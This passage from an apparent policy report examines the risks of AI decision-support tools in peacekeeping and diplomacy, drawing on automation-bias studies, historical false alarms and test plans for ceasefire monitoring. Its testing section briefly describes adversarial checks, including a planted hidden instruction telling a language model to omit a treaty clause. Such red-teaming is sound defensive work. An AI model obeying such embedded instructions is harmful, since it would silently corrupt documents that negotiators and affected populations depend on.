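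A model that escalates too readily can make a good opponent for this kind of practice. It can play a faction that wants the talks to fail, so that staff can rehearse keeping the main parties negotiating after a provocation. It is less suited to playing a cautious government or an exhausted rebel movement. Staff who practise only against players that never make concessions may fail to recognise a concession from a real party, so people who know the parties should play some of the roles.

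## How one error can harm very many people

A wrong output does harm when someone accepts it and acts on it. A mistake in a rehearsal harms nobody, because it leads to no orders. In real use, the damage depends on how many people the decision covers and how long it takes to undo.

### From a wrong output to an order

In a hypothetical case, 30,000 people have fled a valley and live in nearby camps. A mission's software analyses radio traffic and satellite images and rates the valley "clear of armed groups". The rating is wrong because the fighters have stopped using their radios and moved under the trees.

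| Step | What happens | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The software rates the valley clear | A patrol that goes to look |
| Acceptance | A duty officer, used to correct ratings, forwards it | A call to someone who lives nearby |
| Order | Officials announce that 3,000 people a day will go home | A commander who asks for the evidence |
| Exposure | Families board the buses without having seen the rating | A chance for them to object |
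| Reversal | Fighters attack on the fourth evening, with 12,000 people back | Buses, an open road and camps still standing |

A phone call can correct the mistake before the first bus leaves. After ten days, correcting it is much harder because all 30,000 people are in the valley and the camps may be gone.

Several people may check a rating before anyone acts on it, but each check helps only if the person examines the rating. Suppose one rating in 20 is wrong, the duty officer catches 80 percent of the mistakes, and the commander catches half of the rest. One rating in 200 then leads to a wrong order. If the commander signs without looking, assuming that the officer has checked, the rate doubles to one in 100.

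Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that people harmed by a state's foreign policy may be unable to hold anyone accountable, move elsewhere or remedy the harm. Many of them live abroad and have no vote in the country that made the decision. Governments are also reluctant to admit errors, which leaves less time to correct them.

### What makes the harm larger

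Decisions in a conflict often cover a whole town or district. If software estimates the population of a besieged town at 40,000 when it is actually 50,000, and a negotiator agrees to a food convoy sized for the lower figure, the average ration falls by a fifth.

Speed reduces the chance of catching a mistake. An officer who reviews 90 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has more than five minutes for each. If faster software produces 900, the officer has 32 seconds for each. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites research on existing AI-enabled weapons whose speed leaves their human controllers feeling outpaced and overwhelmed.

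An article in *War on the Rocks* (2026) blames institutions more than software. It argues that if an army rewards speed and apparent certainty, AI will narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. This differs from automation bias, in which the user can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight. Teaching commanders to question a recommendation won't help much if they were never shown the better option. Similarly, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that a machine-made list of responses to a nuclear crisis might leave out creative solutions.

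A missile strike or a leaked secret cannot be undone, whereas a patrol sent to the wrong village can turn round. Switching off a faulty tool may not end its influence either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased tool kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

An opponent's reaction can further increase the harm from an error, as in the hypothetical case of the rocket blamed on the wrong side. If a government mobilises because it wrongly expects an attack, its rival may mobilise in response, which makes the original prediction appear correct.

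### Ten institutions and one model

The same error can also occur in many places at once. Suppose ten institutions, among them a UN mission, several foreign ministries and some aid agencies, each assess whether a ceasefire is about to collapse. Each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong together is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 10

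C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k institutions are wrong. The sum is about 3 in a million. If all ten rely on one model that errs for all of them at once, the chance is 1 in 20.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of institutions wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that six or more are wrong | About 3 in a million | 1 in 20 |

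The average number of institutions that err is the same in both columns, and a shared model makes it less likely that any of them errs. If each error did a fixed amount of harm, sharing a model would not change the expected total. But an error does more harm when no other institution can correct it or make up for it. When one agency wrongly withdraws its staff, the other nine can feed the people it left behind, but if all ten withdraw, none is left to help.

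Real institutions fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small shared risk makes many errors at once much more likely. If one percentage point of each institution's 5 percent risk comes from a cause that affects them all, the chance of six or more errors is about 1 in 100. Buying from different suppliers may not remove that common cause, since two products can use the same language model or the same records of past violence.

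Shared errors also look like independent confirmation. In the earlier forecasting example, one warning raised the chance of violence in a district from 1 percent to 14 percent. A second warning from an independent tool of the same quality would raise it to about 72 percent. If the second warning comes from another ministry's copy of the first tool, the chance is still 14 percent, but a minister who sees two ministries agree may believe it is 72 percent.

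Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers and model families could cause failures across ministries and allied countries. They explain that outsiders can't measure the danger because governments classify much of their use of AI and suppliers have commercial reasons to stay silent. As a result, nobody knows how many institutions depend on the same few models.

### How often people accept wrong advice

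These calculations assume that people act on the tool's output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this assumption with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the aircraft's features were hidden.

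In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right. In the control rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answers.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the task was harder, when the adviser had been well tested, and when they had done badly during practice. A well-tested human persuaded more people than a well-tested AI, but the AI persuaded more when both were still in testing.

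Other things being equal, the people who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer on its advice, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but too little to see its limits. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's knowledge questions correctly, so few people were at the top of the scale. The advice could also be correct, so switching was often the right choice. The figures are therefore better evidence of how far advice sways people than of how often it misleads them.

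Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and distinguished helpful advice from harmful advice. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. The totals behind these percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following it, compared with 18 percent for the public.

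Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, although they acknowledge that some people may have been sure of their own answer. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

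Other experiments found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people eight images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked how one of them had been marked. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in a university sample of 135 and 67 percent of the time in an online sample of 423. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the university sample and from 65 to 41 percent in the online sample. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously.

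Soldiers may instead be too reluctant to follow an algorithm's recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel were strongly averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But people in an experiment know that researchers will look at their choices, and they have no queue of targets waiting, so they may act differently in real operations.

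Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not check a fading memory, and they were only about 55 percent confident before the robot gave its opinion. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found that software that labels objects on a screen made no significant difference to decisions to shoot in simple scenarios where people trusted their own eyes. An analyst at headquarters who reads about a distant valley is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

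Feedback also affects how often a wrong model persuades people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions of science, logic and probability with a language model. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the accurate one 38 percent. People in a peace process may not learn the right answer for months, if ever.

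A more accurate tool can lead people to check its output less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people accept more errors from automation that is always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases and its users catch half the errors, so errors remain in 2.5 percent of cases. If a better version is wrong in only 2 percent of cases but its users stop checking, all of its errors remain, and most of the improvement is lost.

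Accidents have been linked both to relying on automated systems and to rejecting their output. In 2003 two failures involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected this identification under stress. The US Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

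### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

Governments relied on computer scores in wars long before language models existed. In 1967 the United States introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in South Vietnam. Every month, American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators of security and development, and a computer combined the results. Officials called people in places graded A, B or C "relatively secure". By the end of 1967 this group made up 67 percent of the population, and President Johnson's administration cited the figures as evidence of progress. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns in the Tet Offensive.

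The grades had obvious weaknesses. An adviser might cover dozens of hamlets, speak little Vietnamese and depend on local officials for information, while superiors wanted to see improvement. But the Simulmatics Corporation studied the system for the US military in 1968 and judged it reasonably sound for following trends. It is also unfair to blame the system for the surprise at Tet, because the grades described conditions in each place and were never a forecast, and American intelligence agencies were already arguing about the enemy's strength.

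The evidence of harm is firmer for a later version, which turned the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 to 5. The computer rounded this score to a whole number before printing it, so hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were graded 2 and 3 although they were practically alike. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín recovered the unrounded scores and reported in 2018 that American forces bombed hamlets more heavily if rounding had put them in the less secure grade. They also found that the bombing strengthened the insurgency.

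Planners had other information besides the grade, so the comparison can't show that rounding caused any particular strike. Across many hamlets, however, it gives good reason to think that people were bombed more heavily because of rounding. They had no way to learn their hamlet's score or dispute it.

### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, ordered a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme's name, RYAN, comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Some of the instructions are public because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, copied them and later published them with the historian Christopher Andrew. Under these instructions, officers had to watch for signs such as lights in government offices at night and unusual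 activity at blood-donor centres.

Gordievsky said that officers in London did not expect an attack but reported alarming signs because headquarters had asked for them, and that headquarters then treated the reports as evidence. A list made up only of signs of war will produce some matches in any large capital, and lit windows have many innocent explanations.

The KGB also used a computer model. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes how it weighed some 40,000 items of military, political and economic data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent or above, and by 1984 the figure was 45 percent. This precise-looking figure depended on weights that someone had chosen and on the assumption that a stronger America would attack.

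In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on "a hair trigger". US intelligence analysts had judged in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued from Eastern European archives that the exercise had caused no serious war scare and that RYAN was still being set up at the time.

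The evidence for the circular reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it nearly started a war. Nobody has shown that the computer's score changed a Soviet decision. If the score did make leaders more fearful, they had no easy way to correct it, because they would expect a rival planning a surprise attack to deny it.

### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber force. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found no sign of missiles, and dismissed the warning within minutes.

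On 3 June 1980 the screens showed missiles again, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault returned three days later. Investigators traced it to a computer chip worth less than a dollar, which had replaced zeros with 2s in a message giving the number of missiles.

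The main public records are a report that Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart wrote for the Senate in October 1980 and a 1981 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government. The senators found that in 18 months NORAD had held 147 conferences to judge whether a signal might be an attack, in addition to four alerts that were more serious. This gave staff a lot of useful practice at rejecting false warnings, but it could also have made them slow to believe a real one.

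Some details remain in dispute. Early accounts attributed the 1979 alarm to an operator loading a training tape. Later inquiries pointed to test data from software development that had entered the live system, though officials could not fully reconstruct how. The former CIA director Robert Gates writes in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a night-time call reporting 2,200 incoming missiles and was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the warning. A night-time call fits the June 1980 alarm better than the November 1979 one, which came in the morning, but accounts differ on the date.

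People also disagree about what to conclude from the incidents. Defenders of the system can say that the checks worked every time. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied these alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), was less reassured, because safety measures can interact in unexpected ways. In either reading, the officers could check sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer and get an answer before anyone had to decide, which many users of decision-support tools cannot do.

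### Lavender in Gaza

The closest recent case of people quickly approving machine recommendations is the reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

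If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. Outsiders cannot work out from public records how many people died because of these errors. The number could be lower than 3,700, since not every name led to a strike, or higher, since strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, judge that the early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

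On that reading, responsibility shifts towards the commanders, but the harm may be just as great. If commanders knowingly accept that one identification in ten will be wrong, a careful reviewer who follows their rules can still approve a wrong identification. Better training against automation bias would not fix this, because the error would come from the policy.

Lavender is a poor model for most peacekeeping. An army at war uses such lists to decide whom to kill. Peacekeepers may use force only within narrow limits, usually in self-defence or to protect civilians. They mostly use their tools to decide where to send patrols, so their worst errors are likely to leave people unprotected. The closest parallel to Lavender is software that singles out people, for example by marking suspicious social media accounts. A reviewer with hundreds of names will have little time to check each one, and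 if the mission passes the list to a government, the people on it may be arrested without learning why.

### People make the same errors without tools

Governments have made errors on this scale without these tools. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq after claiming that it had chemical and biological weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about those weapons. Holbrook and colleagues, who also worry about AI, attribute some of the civilian deaths in American drone strikes to human bias. Official counts of civilian deaths in these strikes are in the hundreds, and independent estimates reach the low thousands.

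Human errors aren't independent either. Before the invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, known as Curveball, who was lying. Several agencies repeated his story, and their agreement made it seem better supported. The calculation that gave 3 in a million therefore makes human institutions look more reliable than they are, because they read one another's reports and often trust the same sources.

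The fair comparison is between the tool and what people do now. Suppose the ten institutions currently make independent assessments that are each wrong 8 percent of the time, and a shared model would be wrong 5 percent of the time. With the model, the average number of wrong institutions would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, but the chance that six or more are wrong together would rise from about 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. The model is better if the harm from each error adds up, as when each institution plans its own food deliveries, but it may be much worse if the danger is that everyone makes the same mistake, as when ten governments decide whether an attack has begun.

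The answer changes again if the institutions already make the same errors, for example because they all rely on one informant who is wrong 8 percent of the time. In that case, the shared model improves both figures. Keeping the informant as a separate check would be better still, provided the model had not learned from the informant's reports. Few institutions know which of these situations they are in, because they seldom record how often their own assessments are wrong.

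## Testing a tool before anyone relies on it

An institution that records its own mistakes can compare them with a tool's before anyone acts on the tool's output. There are few published tests to copy. In a study published in July 2026, Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers on AI, its governance and related subjects for tests of AI on foreign-policy work, and found 12 that were directly relevant. Five dealt with real statecraft, including the two 2024 studies of escalation in simulated crises, and seven used games such as Diplomacy.

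The screening covered only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed tests described in papers on other subjects. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments and suppliers may run classified tests. If so, the real gap is smaller than it appears from published work, but mediators and UN missions still can't learn from tests they never see.

One reason for the gap is that diplomatic decisions seldom have an agreed right answer to score a tool against. Parties hide what they want, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. If a tool advises an envoy to delay talks by a month and the talks then succeed, the delay may have helped, or it may have prolonged the war needlessly. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose testing bounded tasks, such as mapping the actors in a dispute or tracking compliance with an agreement. A tester can count the actors missing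 from a map, for example.

### One task, one user and the harm of each error

The claim that a tool "supports mediators" is too vague to test. A testable task is listing every deadline in a draft ceasefire agreement for the lawyer who checks the draft. Two experienced lawyers can mark the deadlines in 40 old agreements, resolve any disagreements, and count how many deadlines the tool missed or wrongly added. The choice of user matters because a minister who reads only the list will not notice an omission that a lawyer reading the whole draft might catch.

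The tester then writes down whom each kind of error would hurt. If the list leaves out the date for withdrawing heavy guns, one side may break the agreement by accident and the other may open fire. An invented deadline wastes a few minutes of the lawyer's time. The tester should therefore count the two errors separately and set a much stricter limit for omissions.

The baseline is existing practice, in this case lawyers working without the tool. Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people alone, the tool alone and the two together. Suppose the lawyers find 90 percent of the deadlines and the tool finds 94 percent. If their misses were independent and the lawyers read as carefully as before, together they would find 99.4 percent. If together they find only 95 percent, the lawyers have probably started to rely on the tool's list. That is still better than the lawyers alone, but almost half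 of the possible improvement is lost.

### Past cases and false inputs

A language model may have been trained on well-known peace agreements, so testers should use unpublished drafts or change the names, dates and sums in published agreements. The buyer should choose the test documents and not share them with the supplier.

Testers should also wait before scoring forecasts, because some events are recorded late. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) finds that the delays follow patterns and differ across contexts. A tester who scores last week's forecasts today may count a correct warning as a false alarm because nobody has recorded the attack yet. This will make the tool look worst where reports arrive latest. The tester should still give the tool only the data that were available on the day of the forecast, without later corrections.

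Next, testers should try to fool the tool with a forged incident report, an old photograph with a new date, or a document with a hidden instruction telling a language model to leave out a clause. They should also cut off one of its data sources to see whether it treats missing reports as a sign of peace. The tool passes if it flags the problem or gives no answer. If one fake phone call can move a village to the top of the risk list, an armed group can use that to draw patrols away from its real target.

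### Shadow use on live data

Hospitals call shadow use a silent trial, because the tool runs on live data but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a program that uses kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants will need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90. On new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the program classified every kidney as obstructed.

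The new patients were younger, but adjusting for their age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the original images had been saved as JPEGs and the new ones as PNGs. When the team converted the new images, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and after retraining it was about 0.91 on a further group of patients. A test on the old images alone could not have revealed the problem. A peacekeeping mission could have the same problem if it bought cameras that compressed pictures differently.

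Testers also have to watch people use the tool at work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checked clinicians' decisions at Penda, a group of clinics in Kenya. Observers found that slow computer systems kept the advice from arriving in time, a problem that earlier tests had missed. Penda later gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it in shadow, with its output hidden, for the others. It could then compare the two groups in cases where the tool showed an alert or would have shown one. An organisation needs such a comparison after shadow use, because it can't find out whether users accept bad advice while the output is hidden from them.

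Medicine has no formal guidelines for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported scores such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the tool's outputs against what clinicians found on site. A mission can avoid this weakness by deciding before the trial who will establish what happened, and by withholding the tool's output from that person until they have done so.

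### How many trials a rare failure needs

A few good answers reveal little about rare failures. If a tool gives dangerous advice one time in ten, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of passing five independent trials without a failure, so a buyer who watches five demonstrations will often see no failure and approve it. The buyer would need 29 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

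The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Dangerous answers in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
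| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than these limits, or even zero. But 300 trials are too few to establish that it is below one in 1,000, even if the tool passes all of them.

These figures also hold only if the trials are independent. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and words each one ten ways, a tool that handles one version will probably handle the other nine. In the worst case, the 300 trials carry as much information as 30, and the limit is close to 10 percent. New scenarios therefore add more information than new wordings, although rewording helps to measure how unstable the answers are.

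Pozniak and Sania's search has the same limitation. To check for missed papers, they examined 500 that their keywords would have excluded and found none that belonged. If those 500 were a random sample, up to 0.6 percent of the excluded papers, or about 470, could be relevant. The true number is probably far smaller, since a relevant paper would usually contain the keywords, but this check alone cannot rule out a large number of omissions.

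Testers can sometimes estimate the risk of failures that are too rare to observe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, which let them forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. These forecasts are reliable only if later questions resemble the tested ones, so they offer little protection against an opponent who writes a new kind of question to cause a failure.

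### Limits, withdrawal and updates

The organisation should set its limits before it sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a project will be tempted to set them just below whatever the tool scored. Kwong and colleagues aimed to detect 90 percent of obstructed kidneys because missing one would do particular harm, and their clinicians agreed on that target. The limits should also state where and for which decisions people may use the tool, because success at listing deadlines is not evidence that it can suggest a good compromise.

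A separate limit should trigger the tool's withdrawal. Staff on night duty need to know which event requires switching it off, and must be able to do so without waiting for the supplier. They also need a way to work without it. If nobody has compiled the nightly report by hand for two years, switching the tool off may be more dangerous than continuing to use it.

Approval applies only to the version the organisation tested. Suppliers release new models, organisations change their prompts, and the stored documents change, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out. After any of these changes, testers can rerun a fixed set of cases and look for answers that were right before and are now wrong. They also need to add new cases regularly, or the developers will gradually fit the tool to the old ones. Even in medicine, there is little direct evidence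 of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

### A test plan for flagging ceasefire violations

In this invented example, a monitoring mission wants software to help its night shift notice possible violations along a ceasefire line. The mission writes the following plan before it buys anything.

| Part of the plan | What the mission decides |
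|---|---|
| Task and user | Flag possible violations within ten minutes, for the duty monitor |
| Inputs | 20 microphones, six cameras, patrol logs, and notices of military training and quarry blasting |
| Human role | The monitor checks the recording behind every flag and decides whether to log a violation; the tool never names the side responsible or contacts the parties |
| Harm of errors | A missed attack goes uninvestigated; a false flag may lead to a false accusation |
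| Baseline | The present night shift, working without the tool |
| Past cases | 600 events from last year, with those after September hidden from the supplier |
| False inputs | Fireworks, thunder, replayed gunfire, a cut cable, a wrong clock, a forged patrol log |
| Shadow use | Eight weeks, with three monitors judging the evidence without seeing which events the tool flagged |
| Measures | Share of violations flagged, share of flags that are right, delay and time out of service, with results for each sector |
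| Limits for use | At least 85 percent of violations flagged, at least half of flags right, no more than ten flags a night |
| Switch-off | The mission reports a flagged violation to the parties and it proves false, or someone has tampered with the inputs |
| After an update | Repeat the tests on past cases and false inputs, then two more weeks of shadow use |

Over the 56 nights of shadow use, the tool raises 320 flags, and the panel confirms 184 of them as violations. The night shift independently finds 150 violations, and the tool flags 138 of these, or 92 percent. If the tool also flags 92 percent of the violations the night shift misses, its 184 correct flags are 92 percent of all violations, which puts the total at 200. On that estimate, the night shift finds 75 percent of the violations. Together, the night shift and the tool find 196, so about four go undetected.

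The tool meets all three limits, since 57.5 percent of its flags were right and it raised fewer than six a night. But the estimate of 200 assumes that the staff and the tool don't tend to miss the same raids. Both may miss a raid behind a hill, out of range of every microphone, in which case the true total is higher and both detection rates are lower. Listening to the recordings again won't reveal such a raid, but patrols sent to quiet places might.

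The overall result also hides a problem in the northern sector, where the tool flagged only six of the ten violations the staff found. With so few cases, its true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The mission can start using the tool in the other sectors and keep testing it in shadow mode in the north until there is more evidence.

Eight weeks is also too short to reveal rare breakdowns. Even if the tool never went out of service during the 56 nights of the trial, it could still fail on about 5 percent of nights, or 19 nights a year. The night shift should therefore work without the tool regularly, perhaps one night in ten, to stay able to do so. These nights also provide new baseline figures.

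The switch-off rule is strict because one false accusation can restart the fighting. Some monitors may object that the tool will be off for much of the year because of mistakes a person would be forgiven for. The mission could allow a quick return to service if an inquiry finds that the recording would have misled any careful listener. It should write that exception into the plan before any mistake happens, so that the exception isn't made to excuse a particular one.

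### OCHA's reviews of humanitarian forecasts

Outside experts already review forecasting models for the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data set out a first draft of the process in *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) because aid work had no common standard for judging such models. The centre revised the process in 2020 and 2021 and still invites submissions and reviewers.

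The review has five steps. The model's owner submits a description, and a technical expert assesses it. The owner then submits a plan of the actions the forecast will trigger, an ethics expert reviews the possible harm, and OCHA issues a final report. The ethics expert fills in a grid that pairs groups such as the affected population, the host government and donors with concerns such as false alarms, missed crises and attempts to manipulate the model. The people affected may find a missed crisis unacceptable, while a donor may worry more about a false alarm.

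The order of the steps makes sense because nobody can judge the harm of a false alarm before knowing what the alarm will trigger. The Danish Refugee Council submitted a model that predicts displacement one to three years ahead. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* explains that the reviewers completed only the first two steps because the council had not yet defined any action that would follow from a forecast.

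Two reviews published in 2022 show the kinds of problems outsiders can find. OCHA had planned a 15-million-dollar drought programme for Burkina Faso that a rainfall forecast would trigger. According to OCHA's *Model Report* (2022), the reviewers judged it ready for a pilot but wanted more thought about the effects of a false alarm and the risks of acting in a country affected by conflict. The plan also included no way to stop the trigger, although an evaluation of an earlier programme in Ethiopia had recommended one.

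The other review covered a typhoon model for the Philippines. The Netherlands Red Cross' *Model Report* (2022) records that the model did not predict an extreme event from Typhoon Goni in 2020 until a few hours before landfall. In 2019, the forecast for Typhoon Phanfone crossed the threshold for action only 12 hours before landfall, too late to plan any response. The reviewers asked the model's owner to state how large an error was acceptable and to prepare for the model's failure. The Centre for Humanitarian Data has since used the same process to review a conflict forecasting tool, ACLED's CAST, and published its report in September 2024.

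OCHA's process has weaknesses that a peacekeeping mission would need to fix. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), based on workshops with OCHA's team, notes that reviewers volunteer in their spare time. They depend on what the owner tells them, and an owner may leave out embarrassing facts. The owner doesn't have to make the recommended changes and, under the 2019 draft, decides whether to publish the results. That draft expected a review to take one or two months, but the typhoon review took about ten.

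A mission could pay its reviewers, give them access to the raw test results, and buy the tool only if their most serious objections are satisfactorily answered. Where security prevents full publication, the mission could still publish the limits and whether the tool met them. Such a review would cost money and delay the tool's use, so it makes more sense for a tool that directs patrols than for one that translates newsletters.

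### What testing cannot settle

Some crises are too rare to provide enough cases for testing a tool. Suppose historians can find eight ceasefires that collapsed in circumstances like the present one, and a tool judges all eight correctly. Its true error rate could still be as high as 31 percent, and the eight cases may differ from the next one in ways nobody has noticed. Simulated crises can't replace the missing cases, because a simulation's rules and wording can change a model's answers.

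Opponents can also change their behaviour once they know how a tool works. Fighters who learn that the mission ignores loud bangs during quarry blasting may shell at the same hour. A tool that passed its test in June would then fail in September, even with the same software. Testers who know the area will catch some of these tricks by repeatedly trying to fool the tool, but the fighters have more time and a stronger reason to find others.

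Keeping tests secret gives only partial protection. Pozniak and Sania suggest restricting access to evaluations that explore a system's weaknesses, since publishing them could help an opponent. But parties to a ceasefire have little reason to trust a monitoring tool if they know nothing about how it was tested. The mission can give both sides the method, the limits and the overall results, while keeping the specific false inputs secret.

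People may also accept every test result and still disagree about whether the tool is good, because they want different kinds of peace. A mission that judges a tool by how far it reduces shooting may rate it highly on a quiet front where thousands of families still can't go home. A government may value that quiet, while the displaced families may see it as a way to make their loss permanent. Pozniak and Sania call defining success "partly a political act" and acknowledge that some critics object to any benchmark of foreign policy for this reason. Testers can report deaths, returns home and prisoner releases separately, but they have no technical basis for deciding how many months of delayed return are worth one life saved.

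## Who decides, who consents and which rules apply

Weighing lives against delayed returns is a political judgement, so whoever makes it needs the authority to do so. Organisations that use decision-support tools usually promise that a person will make the final decision. How much control that person has in practice depends on what they know, how much time they have and what happens if they reject the tool's recommendation.

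### More than a signature

In a hypothetical case, a peacekeeping mission helps run a programme that gives former fighters cash and job training. Software screens 600 applicants and marks 60 as likely to rejoin an armed group, which would exclude them from the programme. The mission requires a person to approve the list.

| What authority needs | Real authority | Formal approval |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | One officer answers for each exclusion | "The committee" approves the list |
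| Time | 20 minutes for each name | One hour for all 60 |
| Independent information | An interview and a call to the applicant's village | The software's summary of its own reasons |
| Power to refuse | The officer can strike out a name | Striking out a name needs a colonel's permission |
| A record of reasons | A sentence on what decided each case | A signature at the bottom |

At twenty minutes a name, 60 names take one officer 20 hours, or two and a half working days. If the mission wants an answer by the evening, it has to assign more officers or accept a shorter list. The extra information has to come from outside the software, because an officer can't tell from a summary of the same records that a neighbour with a grudge invented the report that led to a mark.

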